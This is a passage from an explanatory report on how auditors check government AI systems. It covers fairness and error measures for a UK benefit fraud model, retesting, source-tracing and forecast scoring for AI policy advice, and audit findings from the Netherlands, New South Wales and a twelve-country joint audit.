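| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department regards it as a good sign when both figures are above 1 or both are below it. This rule ignores the size of the difference between the figures, so the model did well on couples even though it referred them almost as often as single people and employees refused only about a quarter as large a share of those referrals. If employees refused 40 per cent of the single people referred, for example, they refused about 10 per cent of the couples, so about nine in ten checks on couples found nothing. The department accepted that the results for older claimants and non-UK nationals needed action, and decided to retrain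 the model.

Employees refused about the same share of referrals for UK and non-UK nationals. This may mean that a larger share of the requests made in the name of non-UK nationals were fraudulent, and the department suggests as much, noting that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances. But because the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, they were at least 2.27 times as likely to face a check that ended in approval. The department says the median delay for approved requests was one day.

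The IMA, which monitors citizens' rights, examined classified information about the model and was satisfied that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in it (IMA, 2026). The disparity could still arise because other facts about a request can be correlated with nationality. Inspecting the inputs only detects direct use of a characteristic, so unequal treatment with other causes has to be found by comparing results. Removing a characteristic can also create errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research in which ignoring gender could lead a tool to overestimate women's risk of reoffending.

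Auditors can compare groups only if they know who belongs to them. Age was the only legally protected characteristic the DWP measured, because fewer than 70 per cent of the claimants referred as high risk had given usable answers to its equality questions. Civil Service World quotes Amnesty International's warning to MPs that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The two published measures also leave out the fraud the model misses in each group, and a general random sample may include too few people from a small group to measure it. If only 50 of the 1,000 unflagged claims in the invented office come from a small minority, the auditor can expect to find one or two errors among them, too few to estimate a rate. She would need a separate, larger sample of that group.

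Testing many groups increases the risk of false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 unrelated characteristics at the usual 5 per cent threshold, she has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. One remedy is to search for disparities in part of the data and confirm them in the rest. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tested this remedy on language models' errors, shuffled so that any pattern was a coincidence. In one setting, the search found a pattern 22.6 per cent of the time, but a pattern passed the second check only 8.4 per cent of the time.

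### Retesting after a change

An audit covers only the version of the system that was tested. A new version can have the same overall accuracy and still give many people different scores, as the two models in the university admissions experiment did. An office should therefore keep a set of old cases with verified answers, run each new version on them and examine the cases whose results change. If the new version flags 500 honest claimants whom the old one did not, the office can look for what they have in common before it starts using the new version.

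If an AI system is always retested on the same cases, developers may train a new version on them, which makes it look better than it is. Old cases also may not resemble next year's claims. Each retest should therefore include some recent claims that nobody used in training.

Tests on stored cases can also miss faults in how live data reaches the model. A test that fed clean, stored data straight into the formula could have missed both the Allegheny fault and the import problems in Michigan's MiDAS. The European Data Protection Board's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2024) recommends inspecting a system as it is actually implemented, and covers the stages from training to the final decision and its impact. An auditor could follow a sample of claims from the original payslip to the letter the claimant receives.

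The DWP retrains the Advances model if its performance falls significantly or a fairness assessment shows disparities. But a change in a threshold, a supplier's data format or the law can alter results without retraining. The National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool*, developed with five other national audit offices, covers both change control and monitoring in live use.

### Tracing sources and changing the prompt

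An auditor of a policy analysis often has no verified answer to compare it with, but she can check its evidence. Suppose an AI system recommends ending a benefit after six months, in a paper that makes 200 factual claims. She could trace its sources in four steps:

1. Choose 30 claims at random, and add every claim on which the recommendation depends.
2. Open the cited document and find the relevant passage.
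3. Check that the passage supports the claim, including the dates and the people it covers.
4. Repeat any calculation from the original figures.

These steps would catch an invented source, and a real one cited for a point it does not make, as in Deloitte's report. The random sample alone is a weak guarantee, so the auditor also checks every claim that supports the recommendation. If 17 of the 200 claims were wrong, the chance that all 30 sampled claims were right would still be more than one in 20. She still won't find a relevant study that the paper left out unless she searches for it.

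She can also rerun the analysis with a different prompt. Before starting, she decides which changes should make no difference, such as the minister's party or the order of the options. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so she runs each version many times. If the model recommends ending the benefit in 16 of 20 runs when the minister is from one party and in 7 of 20 when the minister is from the other, chance is an unlikely explanation. With only five runs of each version, a difference between four recommendations and two could easily be due to chance.

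The auditor should also make changes that ought to affect the recommendation. If she replaces a study that found a rise in employment with one that found no effect, and the recommendation never changes, the model is probably not using the study. Reruns cannot reveal an error that appears in every version, such as a failure to mention rent arrears.

### Rival analyses

The office can look for errors that recur in every rerun by asking an analyst to answer the same question without seeing the AI system's paper. She finds her own sources and writes down her assumptions, and someone then compares the two papers. If only hers discusses rent arrears, the reviewer can see that the AI system left them out. This takes time, so an office might do it only for the most important papers and a random sample of the rest. Even if the two papers agree, both could be wrong because they relied on the same faulty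 statistics.

A second AI model would be much cheaper, but it may repeat the first model's mistakes. The developers may have trained both on much of the same text, and the office may give both the same approved sources. Suppose each model answers 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If p is that error rate and ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors, the chance that both are wrong is

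p² + ρp(1 − p).

If the two models' errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), both are wrong on 1 per cent of questions, and an answer they agree on has about a 1.2 per cent chance of being wrong. With a correlation of 0.5, these figures rise to 5.5 per cent and 6 per cent. An auditor can estimate the correlation by giving both models questions with known answers and counting how often they fail on the same ones.

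### Standards from intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies also depend on analyses that are hard to verify. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets standards for them in Intelligence Community Directive 203. According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, it established the standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015 and 2023. The 2015 version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), includes nine "tradecraft" standards. Under these, a paper should:

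1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources;
2. express and explain uncertainty;
3. separate evidence from assumptions and judgments;
4. assess plausible alternatives;
5. address what the findings mean for its readers;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how its judgments differ from earlier ones;
8. make accurate judgments;
9. use charts and other visual material where they help.

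The directive was written for human analysts, but several of its rules would make an AI system's papers easier to audit. For example, if a new version of the model reverses last year's advice, the seventh standard would require the paper to identify the new information or reasoning behind the change. A reviewer could then check whether the advice changed because of new evidence or only because the model was updated.

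The directive also gives probability words fixed meanings. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. Likelihood is separate from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst might think an event 70 per cent likely but have low confidence in that figure because it rests on one old report. The directive forbids stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In AlgorithmWatch's test, the chatbot gave opposite policy recommendations with "medium confidence", a phrase that contains no likelihood to compare with later events.

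Each intelligence agency must regularly review its papers against the standards. ODNI also runs reviews across agencies and reports the findings to Congress. An ombudsman handles analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. Reviewers can check whether a paper meets most of the standards by reading it and its sources, but accuracy usually depends on later events, so a careful paper can score well and still be wrong. A language model can add a paragraph on alternatives without seriously considering any, and a reviewer using a checklist may give it credit. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) criticised the scale ODNI used to grade papers and noted that the document describing it did not appear to be public.

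### Scoring forecasts

When an analysis includes forecasts with numbers, an auditor can score them. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)².

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Suppose an AI advisor makes ten forecasts at 80 per cent, and six come true. Each success adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each failure adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The score is

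(6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28.

The advisor scored worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster with no information would get by always saying 50 per cent. It was overconfident, and would have scored 0.24 by saying 60 per cent each time.

If an AI advisor gives each of ten independent forecasts an 80 per cent probability and only six come true, ten forecasts are too few to show that it is overconfident. Even if 80 per cent were the right probability, six or fewer would come true about 12 per cent of the time. Sixty successes in 100 such forecasts would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

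The score also depends on how predictable the events are. If an event happens 5 per cent of the time, a forecaster who always says 5 per cent will get an average score of about 0.05 without distinguishing one case from another. An auditor should therefore compare the advisor with simple rules, such as repeating last year's rate, on the same questions. The office must record each forecast, its deadline and what will count as success before anyone knows the result.

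### When advice changes the outcome

Advice can be hard to audit once the government acts on it, because the auditor can't observe what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the advisor gives an 80 per cent probability that a backlog of benefit claims will exceed 50,000 by March unless the department hires more staff. Ministers approve the hiring, and the backlog peaks at 30,000. The hiring may have kept the backlog below 50,000, or the backlog may have stayed below that level anyway. Scoring the forecast as a failure would penalise advice that may have been useful, but leaving it out would let the advisor raise false alarms without lowering its score.

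A partial solution is to ask for two forecasts before the decision, one with the new staff and one without. The auditor can then score the forecast for the option ministers choose. The department could also test the predicted effect of hiring by adding staff first in some randomly chosen offices and comparing their backlogs with those of the other offices.

Scoring an advisor's estimates only for the chosen options can also mislead. Suppose the advisor estimates the cost of five programmes, and its errors are random, some too high and some too low. Ministers who choose the cheapest will tend to choose one whose cost the advisor has underestimated. That programme will probably go over budget even if the five estimates are right on average. An auditor needs to see all five estimates, including those for the programmes that ministers rejected.

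### The records an auditor needs

An auditor cannot carry out these tests later if the office has kept only the final decision. For a case score, the office should keep:

- the data exactly as the system received it, with links to the original documents;
- the score, the threshold, the version of the model and the time;
- what the official saw on the screen, and any provisional view she recorded first;
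- her decision, her reasons and the time she spent;
- any later appeal, correction or investigation, and whether the case came from a flag or a random sample.

For a policy analysis, the list is different:

- the full prompt, including any standing instructions to the model;
- the approved sources, with copies, dates and the name of whoever approved them;
- the model's version and settings;
- every run and draft, including those that nobody used;
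- the changes that officials made;
- the forecasts, the options considered and the decision.

The unused drafts matter because an official could run a prompt ten times and send ministers only the answer she liked, and the final paper would not show that she had done this.

For both kinds of output, the office should also keep a history of changes to the system, the results of each test and a record of how it chose the test cases. Keeping an old version of a model is harder when a supplier runs it, because the supplier may withdraw it, but the contract can require access for a set period. Without access to the old version, an auditor can examine the saved outputs but cannot test whether a different prompt would have changed them.

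These records contain sensitive information about claimants and, in some cases, advice to ministers. An office can limit who sees them and delete them after a fixed period, but it should keep them for at least as long as a claimant can appeal. It may also have good reasons not to publish everything. According to Civil Service World, the DWP redacted 17 fields in its register entry for the Advances model under an exemption for information that could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. Fraudsters could exploit some of those details, but an auditor would still need confidential access to them.

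## What auditors have found, and who is placed to audit

Most completed audits of government AI examine how agencies manage their systems, for example whether they keep a list of them and assess the risks. Far fewer audits have measured how many outputs are wrong.

### Twelve countries' preparedness for AI

A supreme audit institution is a state's independent national audit office. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025) explains that these offices check whether public bodies act lawfully and spend money effectively, and report their results to the legislature. In March 2026, twelve of them published a joint audit of AI. Israel's office led the audit, and the others came from Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland.

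*Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), published by EUROSAI, the European organisation to which these offices belong, describes work done from May 2024 to December 2025. The offices voted on nine topics, ranging from national strategy and budgets to cybersecurity and staff, and divided them into more than 92 questions. They asked how well prepared governments were to use AI, not whether individual outputs were accurate, so they could find a strategy, a budget and a published guideline in a country whose benefits office was sending fraud notices to the wrong people.

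All twelve countries named a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines. Without guidelines, an auditor may have to invent the criteria before testing anything. Fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget, and all reported a shortage of AI experts. All also relied on outside companies for some of their cloud computing, so an auditor may need a supplier's cooperation to see how a system runs.

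Many countries reported that AI projects had raised productivity, but they did not consistently monitor the results, and their measures often focused on efficiency. By such a measure, the hypothetical benefits office would count as a success if it processed claims in half the time, even if twice as many honest claimants lost their payments.

The comparison between countries is rough because the audit offices have different legal powers and some could not get an answer to every question. Six countries' own reports appear in an appendix, but publication was not confirmed for five of the others, which makes it hard for outsiders to check part of the evidence.

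### Counting and checking systems in New South Wales

The Auditor-General of New South Wales, an Australian state, counted 357 AI tools in 21 of the state's 26 largest agencies in 2025, according to iTnews' *NSW auditor*. Agencies used them for tasks such as fraud detection and customer service, though some tools were still pilots.

The total depends heavily on the counting method. iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector* (the text says 257) describes an earlier voluntary survey that only a quarter of the state's 439 public bodies answered. A search of procurement records and government websites then found 702 more possible systems. The survey also covered planned projects and automated tools in general, so its figures are not comparable with the 357. But an auditor who relied on the survey alone might have missed most of the systems.

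In 2026 the Audit Office of NSW looked more closely at ten agencies that used AI heavily or could gain most from it. All ten kept a register of their AI systems, according to *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026). Four of the registers listed only systems that staff had assessed under the state's AI framework, so people could not use them to find unassessed systems.

The auditors also asked whether the agencies had adapted their ordinary procedures to the particular risks of AI.

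| Procedure | Agencies that had considered AI, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Assigning responsibility | 10 |
| Training staff | 8 |
| Managing risk | 5 |
| Testing and managing IT | 4 |
| Buying from suppliers | 1 |

Agencies found it easier to name a responsible person than to change how they tested or bought software. Of the 15 projects the auditors selected, 13 had gone through the state's AI assessment. The other two predated it, although current guidance requires agencies to assess existing systems too. Four of the 15 had no cybersecurity assessment.

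The auditors present the state's seatbelt cameras as a good example. A private company's AI system searches photographs from over 100 million trips for people who are not wearing a seatbelt properly. At least three people check each suspected offence before a driver receives a penalty, and drivers can ask for a review or go to court. The project was one of the first cases the state's AI Review Committee examined.

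These checks give reviewers several chances to catch a false accusation. They are less useful for finding offences that the system missed, because the transport agency promptly and permanently deletes photographs in which the system detects no offence. This protects drivers' privacy, but nobody can later count the missed offences. To estimate how many there are, the agency would have to check a random sample of the photographs before deleting them. The auditors report that the agency monitors the system through regular audits, but they give no rate for false accusations or missed offences.

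Revenue NSW, whose officers make the final decision on seatbelt penalties, received a less favourable review. According to Cyber Daily, the auditors found that its risk assessments for AI and automation in fines and debt collection were incomplete. The state's auditors have planned a separate performance audit of how agencies use AI, which could examine outputs more directly.

Federal agencies in Australia had similar weaknesses. Information Age's *Govt agencies ramp up AI but no policies in place* reports that national auditors found 56 bodies using AI, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Only 27 per cent had internal policies on how to obtain assurance about their AI.

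### Dutch audits since 2021

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's supreme audit institution, has examined both particular algorithms and general preparedness. Its first such audit, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), reported that the Court could analyse the algorithms it had selected and that none of them was a black box. It also warned that the government could become dependent on outside suppliers.

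The Dutch government had no common set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit developed one in consultation with public bodies. It then tested nine algorithms, each from a different organisation, and found that three met all the requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The three included one with a serious effect on people's lives, which decides whether they are medically fit to drive.

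Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that assesses the quality of passport photographs, and could not verify for itself that the assessments were correct. If the software rejected photographs of people with dark skin more often, for example, the office might not notice.

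Six of the nine algorithms examined in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) failed, but the auditors used a risk analysis to choose all nine, so the result cannot be used to estimate how many Dutch government algorithms would fail. Even in a random sample of nine, six failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 30 to more than 90 per cent.

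One of the failures was the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which the police used to forecast where and when incidents were likely. The police did not check it for bias. The minister responsible for digital government promised to work with the organisations on their shortcomings, but the auditors called the police's response particularly worrying.

The police, who had used CAS nationwide since 2017, kept using it for another three and a half years. When they stopped in December 2025, they said its value was unclear because there were "no clear goals or measurable success criteria", according to NL Times' *Dutch police discontinue controversial crime-predicting algorithm CAS*. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* (2025), the government's entry for the system, attributes the decision to a police evaluation, so it is unclear how much the audit contributed.

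The Court of Audit has since found the same problem in part of another police system. In 2026 it examined iTrechter, which analyses data from sensors such as cameras that read number plates. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, the Court's annual report on the justice ministry under its Dutch name, describes how a team that patrols motorways uses the system:

1. A camera scans every passing vehicle.
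2. The algorithm compares the data with profiles of suspicious behaviour and reports a match as a "hit".
3. Officers decide from experience which hits to follow up. One hit alone does not entitle them to use police powers.

The auditors tested iTrechter against 48 risks and concluded that the police at least partly controlled most of them. A public prosecutor has to approve each profile before the police use it, and no profile may run longer than a year. But the police had not done a legally required privacy risk assessment, and they had been trying to replace the outdated software for five years.

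The police did not record what hits on the motorway team's profiles led to, so the auditors could not calculate how many hits officers followed up, or how many of those produced a result. Because of selective labels, better records would still not show what officers missed in the vehicles they chose not to stop.

### Recalculating a probation score

The Dutch justice inspectorate has produced one of the few published error rates, for OxRec, an algorithm that probation officers use to estimate the risk that a suspect or convicted person will reoffend. They use it about 44,000 times a year when advising judges and prosecutors, according to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026).

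Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) reports that someone had swapped formulas in the algorithm, so it had never predicted risk accurately. The inspectors calculated that about a quarter of recommendations contained a wrong risk assessment. If that rate applied to every use, there would be about 11,000 wrong assessments a year. Fewer decisions than that would be wrong if judges had other information and gave the score little weight.

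Ordinary appeals would probably not have revealed this error, since many of the scores were too low. A defendant whose risk is underestimated has no reason to complain, and his lawyer has no reason to question the formula. The inspectors had to examine the calculation itself, because they might not have found the error by asking whether the probation service had a risk policy.

*Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm* (2026), an AI-generated summary from the OECD's AI incident monitor, reports that the probation service has suspended OxRec.

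### Journalists, local auditors and courts

Journalists sometimes examine a system before any official auditor does. From 2015 the Dutch police used a tool called RTI-G to predict whether individuals would become violent. The investigative outlet Follow the Money found that, until mid-2017, the tool consistently gave higher scores to people with Antillean, Moroccan or Somali backgrounds, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour*. Higher scores alone do not show how many predictions were wrong, and the police had never evaluated the tool's effectiveness.

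The police withdrew RTI-G in 2023, citing doubts about its usefulness (NL Times, 2023). They later cited similar doubts about CAS. The journalists had no power to stop the tool, but they could make the police explain publicly why they were using it.

Local audit offices may be closer to the systems that cities use. In December 2021, Rotterdam's audit office warned that the score the city used to predict welfare fraud might depend on factors such as gender and neighbourhood, according to Compact. A member of parliament then asked about algorithms in local government. The interior minister declined to commission a national investigation, partly because municipalities were responsible for investigating their own systems. If each city investigates only its own systems, nobody compares one city's model with another's, even if both cities bought their models from the same supplier.

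A court can stop an entire system as well as correct a single decision. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, violated European privacy rights, and the government had to stop using it. But a court can act only if someone brings a case and the system breaks a law. The police could not show that CAS or RTI-G was useful, but that alone did not make either system unlawful.

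The Dutch data protection authority has wider powers to start its own investigations, but it cannot watch every agency. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the authority warned in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry into childcare benefits. Algorithms and discrimination made up most of the authority's work that year.

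### How the possible checkers compare

The table compares typical arrangements, which vary from country to country.

| Checker | Access | Independence | Skill | Timing | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own unit | Full, if the agency keeps records | Low | Knows the work, may lack technical staff | Before and during use | High, if managers agree |
| Supplier | Full for the software, little for officials' decisions | Low | High for its own product | Before sale and at each update | Can withdraw or repair the product |
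| Central AI office | Mainly what agencies report | Moderate | Can share specialists | Often before launch | Varies, often only advice |
| Supreme audit institution | Broad access to government records | High | Strong in auditing, often short of AI experts | Usually after launch | Usually none |
| Data protection or equality regulator | Legal powers within its field | High | Strong in law, technical skill varies | Often after a complaint | Can be high if the use is unlawful |
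| Court | Evidence from the parties | High | Depends on expert witnesses | After someone sues | High, if the use is unlawful |
| Journalists and researchers | Published, requested or leaked material | High | Varies widely | At any time | None |

Independent auditors criticised CAS but could not shut it down, and the police later ended it themselves. This is a common difficulty. An agency can stop its own system quickly, but its managers may want to keep it because they defended the purchase or promised savings from it. Outside auditors don't have those reasons to protect the system, but they have to persuade the agency, its minister or parliament to act.

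A central AI office has a different conflict. New South Wales established its Office of AI to coordinate AI projects and provide leadership across government, according to Mondaq. Staff in such an office can ask questions early, while a design is still easy to change. However, if ministers judge the office by how widely agencies adopt AI, its staff may be reluctant to recommend against a project.

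Some supreme audit institutions have more power than the table suggests. Genaro-Moya and colleagues note that those in Spain, France and Morocco also have a judicial function, which lets them recover misused public money. An agency might take an audit of a wasteful AI contract more seriously if the auditors could demand the money back, though this would not directly help someone the system had wrongly accused.

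Stopping a system can also do harm. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported that the Social Insurance Bank turned off an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets. Staff then had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Before ordering an agency to stop using a system, a regulator or court should ask what officials will do instead and whether they will make fewer mistakes.

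### Why an audit of the developer is not enough

Suppose an outside auditor examines the company that built the invented office's fraud model. She finds good security and careful testing, and confirms that the model is well calibrated on 10,000 old claims. The office then lowers the flagging threshold, so the model flags many more correct claims. It also connects the model to an employment database that mixes up the records of people with the same name, and gives caseworkers two minutes for each file. The auditor's findings about the company are still true, but a claimant can no longer learn much from them about her chance of being wrongly accused.

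The same applies to a language model that analyses policy. An audit of the developer might test whether the model helps people attack computer systems or gives false answers to standard questions. It would not cover the instructions a cabinet office gives the model, the sources officials approve, or the drafts they discard before a minister sees the paper.

An audit of the agency can also be incomplete if the auditor has no access to the developer. The Dutch identity office could not verify its passport software's judgments, so it could not have shown an auditor how the software reached them. A contract can secure access to the developer, but only one of the ten agencies in New South Wales had considered AI-specific risks in its purchasing.

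### One specialist auditor or several

The strongest reason for creating a single specialist auditor is the shortage of skilled people. All twelve countries in the joint audit lacked AI experts. Genaro-Moya and colleagues add that in the United States, fewer than 1 per cent of graduates who specialised in AI chose government jobs. If a country divides a few experts among five regulators, each regulator may have too few to examine a complex model.

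A single body could also use the same tests everywhere. If two cities bought similar welfare fraud models, it could compare their error rates and warn one city about a fault it had found in the other's model. It would have no reason to treat Rotterdam's model as another body's responsibility.

Others prefer to give the work to existing regulators. Wiggers, a participant in the Dutch debate quoted in Computer Weekly, argues that because algorithms are everywhere, each regulator should monitor those in its own field. The telecoms regulator would check AI in telecoms, for example, and the financial regulator AI in finance. Knowledge of the field can matter as much as knowledge of AI. A machine learning specialist might confirm that a probation tool runs as designed without knowing that probation officers use it on people it was not intended for.

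Different oversight bodies can ask different questions about the same system. A data protection authority asks whether an agency may use someone's nationality, a supreme audit institution asks whether the system is worth its cost, and a court asks whether the decision was lawful. A single body with a narrow view of its task could miss two of these questions.

How much overlap helps depends on whether the checkers share the same blind spot. Suppose each of three bodies has a 40 per cent chance of finding a serious fault in any system it examines. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

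1 − 0.6³ = 78%.

But if all three bodies choose systems from a register that lists only half of those in use, they will find the fault only 39 per cent of the time. One specialist with a complete list and a 60 per cent chance of finding the fault would do better. In this example, completing the register alone would double the three bodies' chance of finding it.

The two approaches can be combined. A central team could employ the scarce experts, maintain the register and lend staff to the regulators and audit offices that needed them. Each regulator or audit office would keep its own legal powers and decide what to investigate. One named body would still have to follow up serious findings, since otherwise each might assume that another was doing so.

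### What auditors are not shown

The Dutch register is far from complete. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 organisations about their AI systems and learned of 433, of which 167 were experimental. Only 5 per cent, or about 22, appeared in the public register. The organisations reported that they had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

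Even these figures depended on what the organisations chose to report. The auditors concluded that the organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, presumably because a higher classification brings more obligations. An auditor who used those labels to decide which systems to examine might miss a dangerous one, and would do better to include a random sample of systems labelled low risk. In August 2025 the Dutch cabinet accepted that progress on registration was still insufficient for proper oversight of high-risk systems (Rijksoverheid, *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op Rapportage AI- en Algoritmerisico's Nederland*, 2025).

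Agencies sometimes lack the information auditors need. The Dutch police could not always demonstrate that iTrechter was secure, which the Court of Audit attributed to outdated software rather than a refusal to cooperate. In other cases officials withhold information deliberately, as when two Australian departments kept it from the Ombudsman during Robodebt. The published result may look the same in both cases, with no error rate.

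An auditor can still report that evidence is missing. Less than three weeks after the report on iTrechter, the Court had answered written questions about it from members of the Dutch parliament, printed in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Asked whether anyone checked the system for discriminatory bias, the Court replied that the police justified the characteristics in each profile it had examined, which reduced the risk of direct discrimination. But the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral profile picks out one group more often. For about half of the profiles, the police had not explicitly explained why they needed the personal data.
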